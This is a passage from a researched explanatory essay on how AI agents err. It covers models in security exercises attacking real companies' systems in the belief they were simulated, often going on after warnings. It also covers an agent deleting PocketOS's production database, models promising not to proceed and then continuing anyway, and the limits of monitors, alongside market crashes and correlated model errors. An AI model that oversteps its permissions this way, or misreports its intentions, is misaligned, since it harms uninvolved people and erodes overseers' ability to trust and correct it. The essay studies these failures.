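| Opus 4.7 | The real company was part of the exercise | It engaged with the company's system in 69% of replays, 67% after a further sign that the company was real, 23% after a notice that access was not permitted, and 0% after a firm ban in its instructions |
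| Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | At the point where it chose its plan, signs of reality raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way |
| Internal research model | The systems it found were part of the exercise | It backed off within ten steps in 5.5% of replays, in 100% when its reasoning began with a statement that the target was real, and in 0% when its reasoning began with a statement that everything was simulated |

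Opus 4.7 best fits the pattern of an unchecked assumption. Evidence about permission made a difference, but more evidence that the company was real did not, because the model had already identified it as real. In the replays, it questioned whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

Mythos 5 is harder to classify. If a model writes that its target may be real and then carries on as before, its belief in a simulation can't be the main reason for its actions. The belief looks more like a rationalisation, as in the experiments on planted hints. Yet it had some influence, because the model always dropped its original plan when a line stated outright that the system was on the public internet. In 22% of those replays, the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

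The research model's decision to stop, which seemed encouraging in July, now looks more like luck. How much luck was involved depends on whether its chances of stopping were independent from one stretch of steps to the next. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten steps, it would stop within 100 steps 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

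All three models were also harder to stop once they had started. In replays, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

Similarly, in a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 mistook an unrelated software project for part of its target and tried to tamper with it. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the run, a warning about harm to real people, added to the model's notes beforehand, cut the share of replays in which the model began the attack from 83% to 13%. Such information had much less effect once the attack had begun. The model gave up the attack in 2% of replays, and in only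 5% when it saw explicit evidence that the developers were real.

The models may have stuck with their guesses partly because they had no acceptable way to fail. A timer shut down the research model's assigned target. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with permission to quit, the model always quit within four turns of losing its target.

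### What a confession is worth

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. It replied that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and listed the rules it had broken. Crane called this a written confession, and many news reports repeated it.

A log of the agent's actions would show whether it looked anything up before deleting the volume, but no log can confirm its stated reason, which was a guess that the deletion would affect only staging. A language model asked to explain itself typically has the record of the conversation, including the rules and the damage. It can write a fitting explanation from that record, and a different model given the same record could do so too.

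In its replays, Anthropic gave Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 the records of runs that other models had produced and asked whether the reasoning had been biased. Both models admitted bias nearly every time. The admissions may well have been correct, but the models could not have been remembering the runs, because neither had taken part in them.

The answers also changed with the question. Opus 4.7 said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had permission to access the real company's system. When then asked who had given that permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had none. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when asked why it was going ahead despite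 that chance.

Such promises are no more reliable. In 225 of 300 answers, the research model said it would not proceed against a target it knew to be real. In 210 of those 225 cases it continued its task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

Nisbett and Wilson found that people's accounts of their own motives have similar weaknesses. A confession is still useful as a hypothesis. Researchers could test the PocketOS agent's confession by replaying the task many times, with a note in half the replays saying that staging and the live system share the volume. If the note prevented the deletion, the agent's explanation would have some support.

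### Human-like, or only familiar?

The agents in these cases are easy to compare to people, such as a hurried engineer who deletes the wrong disk or an investigator who bends the evidence to fit a theory. The PocketOS case supports the comparison fairly well, because Crane's assumption about his token was much like the agent's about the volume.

The details of the other cases fit the comparison with human error less well. Mythos 5 thought the internet was simulated partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year. No human tester would make that mistake, but a model's training text ends some time before people use the model, so the actual date can look invented.

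Training may also explain why the models so readily believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulated, which may bias its models towards that conclusion whenever they are unsure. Because the conclusion is usually right in training, a model could have learned it there as a heuristic rather than from people.

During a very long run, the system replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary. Before the second summary, Mythos 5 almost never acknowledged that it might be affecting real systems, but immediately afterwards it did so in about 40% of its answers. This is strange by human standards, because people's doubts don't usually return when their notes are condensed.

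So "human-like" describes how these errors read more than it explains why they happen. A proper test would put human professionals through the same exercises with the same false instructions. Without such a test, the best available comparison is Anthropic's opinion, in its July post, that a human participant would probably have realized from the lengths Mythos 5 had to go to that this was no longer just an exercise. If that is right, a person would have been less likely to make this particular mistake.

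### Counting the accidents

Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs of security exercises where a model might have got online, or about 1 in 23,500. This figure doesn't measure how often agents act on unchecked assumptions, because it excludes guesses that turned out to be right or did no damage outside the exercise. The search also missed the January run, and four of the six runs were repeats of one exercise.

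The incident rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Anthropic later scanned roughly 481 million records, including many that had nothing to do with security, and found no other incidents as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, but this lower rate does not mean the models behaved any better. By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, or about one in five. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access in those runs.

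The three figures are compatible because

rate of incidents = how often the dangerous conditions arise × how often the model does harm when they do.

A very low overall rate of harm can coexist with a high chance of harm when a model has a task it can't complete and a route to real systems. Anthropic tried to measure that chance with simulated exercises that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Sonnet 5 in 12%. These figures probably overstate the danger, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and some models correctly concluded that they were in a simulation.

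All of these counts except AISI's come from the company that makes the models. Public registers are more independent, and both the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) and the AI Incident Database record the PocketOS case. But registers list only reported accidents, not the runs in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how often accidents happen. They also miss accidents that nobody notices. When Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had broken into, the two it reached had not detected anything.

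METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the incidents using the full transcripts. Its November 2026 report on Anthropic's research is separate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* To estimate how often agents act on unchecked assumptions, researchers would need to take a random sample of ordinary agent runs and count every irreversible action that an agent took without making a check it could have made, including those that turned out fine.

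## What does speed add to an error?

Speed doesn't make any single wrong action worse. It lets a system take more wrong actions before someone stops it. In a simple model,

expected harm before correction = actions per hour × share wrong × harm per wrong action × time to stop (in hours).

Suppose 5% of a program's house valuations are wrong, and it takes the lender an hour to notice and stop the program. At 10 valuations an hour, the lender gets half a wrong valuation on average. At 36,000 an hour, it gets 1,800. To keep the fast program's average at half a wrong valuation, the lender would have to stop it in one second.

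This assumes there is enough work to keep the fast program busy. If the lender has only ten houses, both programs make half an error on average, and the fast one makes it sooner. If the lender has 36,000 houses and nobody checks, either program leaves it with 1,800 bad valuations. But the slow one takes 3,600 hours to make them, or five months of running day and night, and somebody may notice the errors in that time.

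The time to stop includes the time it takes for the error to become visible, for someone to notice it and decide what to do, and for the halt to take effect. If a lender learns of bad valuations only when the houses sell, an off switch that works in a second helps little.

The model is wrong in at least three situations, one of which is a single irreversible act. The agent at PocketOS deleted the live database with one command, and an agent that took one action an hour would have done the same damage.

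An error can also trigger further errors. An inflated valuation might lead to an inflated sale, which the program then uses as evidence when it values the house next door. If the number of errors doubles every minute, there are about a thousand times as many after ten minutes, and one more minute of delay doubles the total. A system that ran twice as fast would double its errors every 30 seconds. After ten minutes it would have made about a thousand times as many errors as the slower one, whereas the simple model predicts only twice as many.

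Harm can also level off. If the lender has money for 200 loans and every valuation leads to a loan, the fast program commits all the money in 20 seconds, and about ten of the valuations are wrong. Later errors lose the lender no more money, so the model's figure of 1,800 is far too high.

Two accidents in financial markets show how much these differences matter. In both, the programs followed fixed rules, without human-like reasoning, and the faults came from the people who wrote, installed or configured them. The accidents are still evidence of what speed does to a fault, whatever its origin.

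### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, began sending unwanted orders. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

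The fault began with an old function named Power Peg, which used a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August that server received the signal and ran Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

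The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

That is about 1,500 trades a second, at an average loss of roughly $115 each. A clerk making the same mistake by hand, at one trade a minute, would have made 45 trades and lost about $5,000. If Knight's loss had built up evenly, a halt after one second would have limited it to about $170,000, and a halt after one minute to about $10 million. It probably didn't, so these figures are only a guide to scale.

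People caused most of the delay. From 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the words "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to prevent the failure at human speed. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading started, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. Their main monitoring tool depended on people watching it, didn't display the limits staff were supposed to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a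 second, so at that rate an automatic stop at the limit would have acted within the first second.

The first attempts at repair made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers began to run Power Peg, which was still installed on them. Removing the latest change is a natural first guess when a system fails on launch day.

Knight had received a smaller warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks accidentally quoted prices based on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

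The SEC concluded that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which according to the SEC (2013) was its first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### The flash crash

The simple model fits Knight's accident fairly well, because one faulty program kept repeating the same mistake. It does not fit the flash crash of 6 May 2010, because several programs reacted to one another. According to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), the Dow Jones index of leading American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen, with no news to explain the swing.

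The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Investors were already nervous that afternoon about government debt in Europe. Offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had fallen by 55% since the morning. Then a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.

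| Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The selling program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, begin selling too, and the E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price drops another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses trading for five seconds |
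| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices steady and then start to recover |
| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund had set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule is reasonable on most days, since heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders were now passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves. If that doubles the trading volume, a program with this rule sells twice as fast, even though there are no new buyers. In an earlier sale, the fund had taken price and time into account and done some of the trading manually, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time it sold 75,000 in about 20 minutes.

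Officials identified the fund as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article quoted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

A separate problem developed in individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to pause after sudden price moves so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together they removed buyers and sellers from the market. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000 because the only remaining offers were placeholders that nobody had expected to use.

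Regulators and economists have disagreed about what caused the 2010 flash crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) found that high-frequency traders contributed to it but did not cause it. When these traders detect that a price is about to move, they take the last contracts available at the old price before slower traders can. On calm days this has little effect, but when many people are selling, it can deepen the fall.

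The CFTC (2015) accused the British trader Navinder Sarao of contributing to the conditions behind the crash by spoofing, or placing orders intending to cancel them. He later admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders that day, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). But Aldrich and colleagues studied the trading millisecond by millisecond and, as Fortune (2016) reported, thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders had caused the crash. Both accounts can be right, since a trader can add to an imbalance that would have been dangerous without him.

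The dispute is mostly about what started the fall. According to the official account, the speed of the fall also helped keep it going, because slower buyers may have been unable or unwilling to respond in time.

Much of the damage was reversible. The exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels, and Kirilenko and colleagues think that such events probably do little harm to markets' ability to allocate resources. Knight, however, had to bear its losses. How fast a system makes mistakes is therefore a poor guide to the final harm unless we also know how much of the damage people can undo.

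### When the first offer wins

In those accidents, the systems were already fast when the fault appeared. An error of judgement can also create a demand for more speed. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft, described in *Magentic Marketplace*, to study AI agents that buy and sell for people. Agents based on language models looked for a restaurant meal or a contractor for invented customers, and other agents replied on behalf of the businesses.

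Each buying agent had instructions to find a seller that met all its customer's requirements at the lowest price. The customer's gain from a purchase was

gain = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any of them. An agent that paid for a meal without the requested outdoor seating therefore left its customer with a loss.

The agents took the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for fast responses over quality. The smallest gap they mention came when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

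These ratios compare early offers with late ones but don't compare their quality, so the conclusion that speed matters more than quality is an inference. It is a fair one if an agent pays before it has seen the alternatives. Bansal and colleagues call the behaviour anchoring, but they also suggest that the agents settle for the first acceptable offer. The second explanation seems more accurate, since an agent that never looks at a second offer makes no later estimate that the first could bias.

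Taking the first offer can be sensible when getting more offers takes a lot of time or effort. A shopper who has driven across town may be right not to visit two more shops. But a program may have to wait only a few seconds for more offers. Suppose three sellers' prices are each equally likely to be anywhere between $20 and $30. The first offer will average $25, and the lowest of the three will average $22.50. An agent that always takes the first offer therefore pays an extra $2.50 on average to save its customer a few seconds.

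The agents did much better when information came all together than when it came in sequence. When three identical businesses appeared together in search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each one about equally often. Order also affected Xiao and Yu's search agents less when they received all the evidence at once. The habit therefore seems to depend on information arriving over time, as it does in a fast market.

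For a seller, the bias makes speed more valuable than a better product. With GPT-4.1's figures, a contractor that moves from third place to first wins 60 jobs in 100 instead of about 13. If it stays third and cuts its price, many of the buyers will already have paid someone else. So it invests in answering faster, and its rivals do the same. They may end up in the same order and charging the same prices as before, but answering in a tenth of the time. One easy way to save time is to check less. The bias therefore raises the number of actions per hour and may also raise the share that are wrong.

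The race is a prediction, because the businesses in the experiment did not learn or adapt. The market and its customers were also synthetic, and the models date from 2025.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the preference for early offers was partly responsible. An agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a bad offer first.

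### Runs at machine speed

Speed can do harm even if no system makes a mistake. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) start from the choice an investor or a bank faces in a crisis, to run or to stay. Staying is better for everyone if the others stay too, but if they are about to pull their money out of a bank, the best response is often to get out first. AI could steady the system by making many firms stay, or it could make them all run, and it could do either very quickly. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours.

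They also argue that faster reactions could turn situations that used to be safe into crises. Suppose a sound bank has $4 billion in cash, and frightened customers are withdrawing $1 billion a day. The cash will last four days, and the central bank needs one day to arrange an emergency loan, so the bank survives. If customers who are just as frightened use programs that withdraw $1 billion an hour, the same $4 billion runs out in four hours, and the bank fails while officials are still preparing the loan.

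Every program in that story might have been correct to withdraw when it did. Better reasoning would not have saved the bank, though a program that wrongly believed others were withdrawing could start the same kind of run.

World Commerce Review's *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* adds that such systems may smooth out small price movements on ordinary days while making extreme ones more likely and more severe. If so, a long quiet period is weak evidence of safety, and it may encourage firms to take more risk. Danielsson's slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026, updated in August), list speed and volatility in markets under stress among the concerns people have raised about AI and finance.

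This argument is based on reasoning about incentives, not on measurements of how AI systems behave in a crisis. The flash crash supports part of it, since automated selling compressed a large fall in prices into minutes. But prices also recovered within minutes, whereas a failed bank usually doesn't recover.

### Can a fast system correct itself?

A fast system can also check itself quickly, which is the best reason to think that speed need not make errors more harmful. If 5% of a program's valuations are wrong, it makes 20 errors in 40 seconds at 36,000 valuations an hour, and in 40 hours at 10 an hour. If an automatic monitor halts the program after the twentieth error, the lender gets 20 bad valuations at either speed, because the monitor stops the faster program proportionally sooner.

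For this to work, the monitor needs a quick way to detect errors. Knight could have had one, since its router only needed to compare outgoing orders with incoming ones, and another part of the system had already recorded that the customers' orders were complete. But that information never reached the router. The best test of a house valuation is the price at which the house eventually sells, and running the program faster doesn't make that price available any sooner.

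The monitor also has to catch errors that the program misses. Suppose it examines every valuation and halts the program at the first error it detects. If it has an even chance of detecting each error, one error gets past it on average before the halt. Suppose instead that the program has one of two equally likely faults, and the monitor always detects the first but never the second. It still detects half the errors on average, but a program with the second fault runs until a person steps in an hour later. Averaged over the two faults, 900 bad valuations get past the monitor instead of one.

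Asking a system to reconsider its own answer may not be enough. Longer thinking did not reduce anchoring in Kraishan's test, so a program that rechecked its own valuation this way might well approve it. A fresh copy of the model can do better. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised signs of a real system that the model had rarely acknowledged during its own run.

False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. The fast program makes 34,200 sound valuations an hour. If the monitor wrongly rejects one in a thousand of them and halts the program each time, the program will stop about 34 times an hour, or every 105 seconds. The operators will soon be tempted to loosen the monitor or switch it off.

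A halt has to be safe as well as correct, and so does the repair that follows. During the flash crash, many firms' systems stopped themselves, which left other people's orders without sensible prices. At Knight, the repair spread the fault to seven more servers. If a single action can do irreversible damage, as a deletion can, the check has to come before it, because even a monitor that reacts within a millisecond is too late.

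Checking every action first slows a program down. One that acts ten times a second drops to five if it spends another tenth of a second checking each action. A lender may accept that, since a valuation in a fifth of a second is still fast. But a seller in a market like the one Bansal and colleagues simulated has a strong reason to skip the check, because a rival that skips it may get its offer in first.

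## Do many copies of a system cancel an error or repeat it?

Copies of a system cancel the errors that differ between them and repeat the errors they share, as people do. Suppose 100 estate agents value a house without talking to each other. One overrates the kitchen and another worries too much about the road, but the average of all 100 is usually closer to the truth than a typical agent's figure. If they all saw the same list price, though, its influence remains in the average however many agents we ask.

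### What averaging removes

Suppose n judgements all have the same variance, and the errors of any two have correlation r. Then

variance of the average = variance of one judgement × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The formula comes from pairing each of the n judgements with every judgement, including itself, which makes n² pairs. The n pairs of a judgement with itself each contribute the variance of a single judgement, and the other n(n − 1) pairs each contribute r times as much. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average.

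The average of 100 judgements has 1% of the variance of a single judgement if the correlation between their errors, r, is 0, and about 60% if r is 0.6. Adding more judgements never brings this share below r. If one agent's valuation is typically off by $20,000, the average of 100 valuations is typically off by $2,000 when r is 0 and by about $15,500 when r is 0.6.

Averaging doesn't reduce a statistical bias that all the judgements share. If the agents' valuations are $15,000 too high on average, so is the average of any number of them.

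An error shared by every copy of a program can look like a bias or a correlation, depending on whether we look at one house or many. On one house, every copy's estimate might be about $15,000 too high, which is a bias. Across a thousand houses, the copies might all be too high on some and all too low on others, so their overall bias could be zero even though their errors are strongly correlated. Averaging the copies' estimates doesn't remove the shared error in either case.

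### Thirty copies of one model

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much averaging helps in practice. They collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They then averaged the logarithms of the estimates from up to 30 copies of a model.

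On any single question, the copies' deviations from their own average were independent, as the argument for averaging requires, but that average was usually far from the truth. For the median model, the error that all copies shared on a question made up 91% of the variance across questions. Averaging 30 copies therefore reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, compared with 74% to 79% if the copies had been unbiased on each question. By the formula, 30 copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

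Accuracy changed little when the copies read each other's answers and revised their own. In teams of five, disagreement fell 93% by the third round, while the shared error stayed the same. A lender who treated agreement between copies as a sign of accuracy would have become more confident for no good reason.

All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Psychologists have long known that people's estimates also drift towards the middle of a range. This tendency accounted for only about a sixth of the error the models shared.

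The models had at most 72 billion parameters and did not use long reasoning, so these percentages may not apply to the strongest systems. Averaging helps more when a model's answers vary widely. It reduced one model's error by 22% on 15 questions about how many objects a container held.

### Failures like industrial accidents

Longer reasoning may make a model's errors less consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same question and split their error into two parts:

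error = bias² + variance,

incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose one program overvalues a house by $20,000 on every run. Another is right on average, but a typical run is $20,000 too high or too low. Both have the same average squared error, but the first has an incoherence of 0 and the second has 1. Averaging 100 runs leaves the first program's estimate $20,000 too high but reduces the second's typical error to $2,000.

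The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error as they reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions take longer and give models more chances to slip, which alone could explain that trend. So Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median for that question had higher incoherence, although their accuracy was about the same. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for most of them, but this effect was much smaller than the difference between longer and shorter runs. Averaging answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged.

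These results are compatible with those on Fermi problems, where the median model had an incoherence of roughly 9% or less by the same definition. Those models gave quick estimates without long reasoning. But the tasks and models differ a lot between the two sets of results, so the length of reasoning may not explain the contrast.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at long tasks, the failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI running a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry and the reactor melts down. They note that averaging over several attempts is often impractical for agents, because they can't retry an irreversible action.

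### Objections to the definition and the prediction

Critics object that "incoherence" is a misleading name for a share of error. A program that values every house at $300,000 has an incoherence of 0, while one whose only fault is a random error of a few dollars has an incoherence of 1. The measure also counts useful randomness as variance, as when a poker player varies when to bluff. Hägele and colleagues answer part of this objection by stressing that they measure the form errors take, not how often they occur.

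In the paper's abstract, the researchers emphasise that larger models were more incoherent in several settings, but critics also point out that incoherence fell or stayed the same as models grew in many of the comparisons. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers now describe the relationship as inconsistent in their own summary.

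The most serious objection is to the prediction about future systems. A model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to a science question may lack the knowledge, so its bias is not evidence of a wrong goal. A system with a hidden goal might also behave perfectly during tests, leaving no bias to measure. Defenders reply that trends measured in small models have often continued in larger ones, and that such trends are a better guide than thought experiments. That is a reason to keep measuring, but it doesn't show that these tests would detect a hidden goal.

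The dispute matters to anyone running many copies because the answer affects how failures cluster. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1% chance of a serious failure. If they fail independently, about ten will fail, and more than 20 hardly ever will. If instead they share a fault that a rare condition triggers, there may be a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. Both cases average ten failures, but an insurer that could plan for about ten might go bankrupt if all 1,000 copies failed together.

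If the industrial-accident prediction is right, the first pattern should be more common on long tasks, and comparing several copies' plans before acting should expose many of the errors. If the critics are right, the experiments give little assurance against the second pattern. Even a highly incoherent system may still have some bias, which every copy would share. Copies that all read the same inflated list price would also share that error, and a fleet of vehicles running the same software could fail together.

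### Different models, similar mistakes

A lender could try to avoid shared errors by buying programs from several companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such programs are. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer, average over pairs | Expected if models guessed among the wrong answers |
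|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

These percentages are not values of r in the averaging formula. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably choose those more often too. The cause of the agreement makes no difference to a lender taking a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%,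 but the vote often failed to select its answer.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all failed on 16 of 480 questions, far more than a standard statistical model predicted from their pairwise correlations. A few questions seem to be too hard for nearly all models. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because it is based on so few cases.

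Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions with known answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so averaging the three forecasts would leave about 85% of the error variance. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging would not remove that bias.

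Spiro cites error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but it's hard to know how much of the difference comes from shared habits of judgement. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors only because they faced the same events.

Spiro found no evidence that the models' biases had spread to forecasters on Metaculus, the site that supplied the questions, but the test was too weak to rule out a small effect. The models' biases varied by topic much as those in human forecasts did before ChatGPT, which would fit the idea that models learn errors from people. That comparison is suggestive at best because it covered only five topics.

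Mixing models still has some value. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program reduced average failures from about 387 to 131. It also describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which mixing models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. On the Fermi problems, teams that mixed five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than the average of single-model teams of those same models, but no mixture of any kind significantly beat the most accurate model alone.

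Similar errors are also a problem when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A lender that uses a second program to check the first could therefore approve a loan because both programs made the same mistake.

### When everyone adopts the better program

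Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The obvious risk is that the algorithm gets a rare case badly wrong for everyone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that monoculture can also do harm under ordinary conditions, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

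In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked applicant who is still available. The algorithm gives both firms the same ranking, while human evaluators judge independently.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Of three applicants, one is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. A human evaluator ranks the outstanding one first 60% of the time, and the algorithm 70%. Otherwise she is equally likely to come second or third.

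| Who ranks the applicants | First firm's chance of hiring her | Second firm's chance | Chance that either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans at both firms | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| Algorithm at the first firm, human at the second | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| Algorithm at both firms | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

If both firms start with human evaluators, the first gains by adopting the algorithm. The second then raises its chance of success from 40.5% to 42.5% by adopting it too, but both firms end up worse off than when they both used humans. If the algorithm ranks a strong candidate last, both firms miss her, whereas an independent evaluator at the second firm might have spotted her.

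Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under fairly general conditions, there is some accuracy above the human level at which this trap occurs. It does not occur if the algorithm is accurate enough. In the example, both firms do better with the algorithm than with humans if it ranks her first more than 76% of the time.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and language models. When 20 firms used different models and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen independently, 0.3% would have got none (0.75 to the twentieth power). If every firm had used the same model and job description, 75% would have got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so rejecting them may not have been a mistake.

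The results were more favourable when each firm had one post to fill and could go further down its list. In the simulated markets where firms used language models, they hired the best applicants least often when they all used the same one. They did best with the latest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed their similarity. When all firms used one model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked more, because the highest-ranked people received several offers and could choose. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in another model of a hiring market.

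A shared error may do less harm in hiring than in some other settings, because each firm has a limited number of posts and an applicant can take only one job. No such limit applies to house valuations, where every lender could overvalue the same kind of house at once.

### One model shopping for everyone

Shopping agents show how a small quirk could move a whole market. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels to separate the effect of position from that of product quality. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose a product to buy.

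All three models favoured the top row but preferred different columns. The table shows how often each model would choose each position if the eight products were identical, based on the researchers' estimates. The last column assumes that each model makes a third of all purchases. Without a position effect, each position would get 12.5% and the top row 50%.

| Position in the top row | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Equal mix |
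|---|---|---|---|---|
| First from left | 11% | 37% | 13% | 21% |
| Second | 27% | 12% | 8% | 16% |
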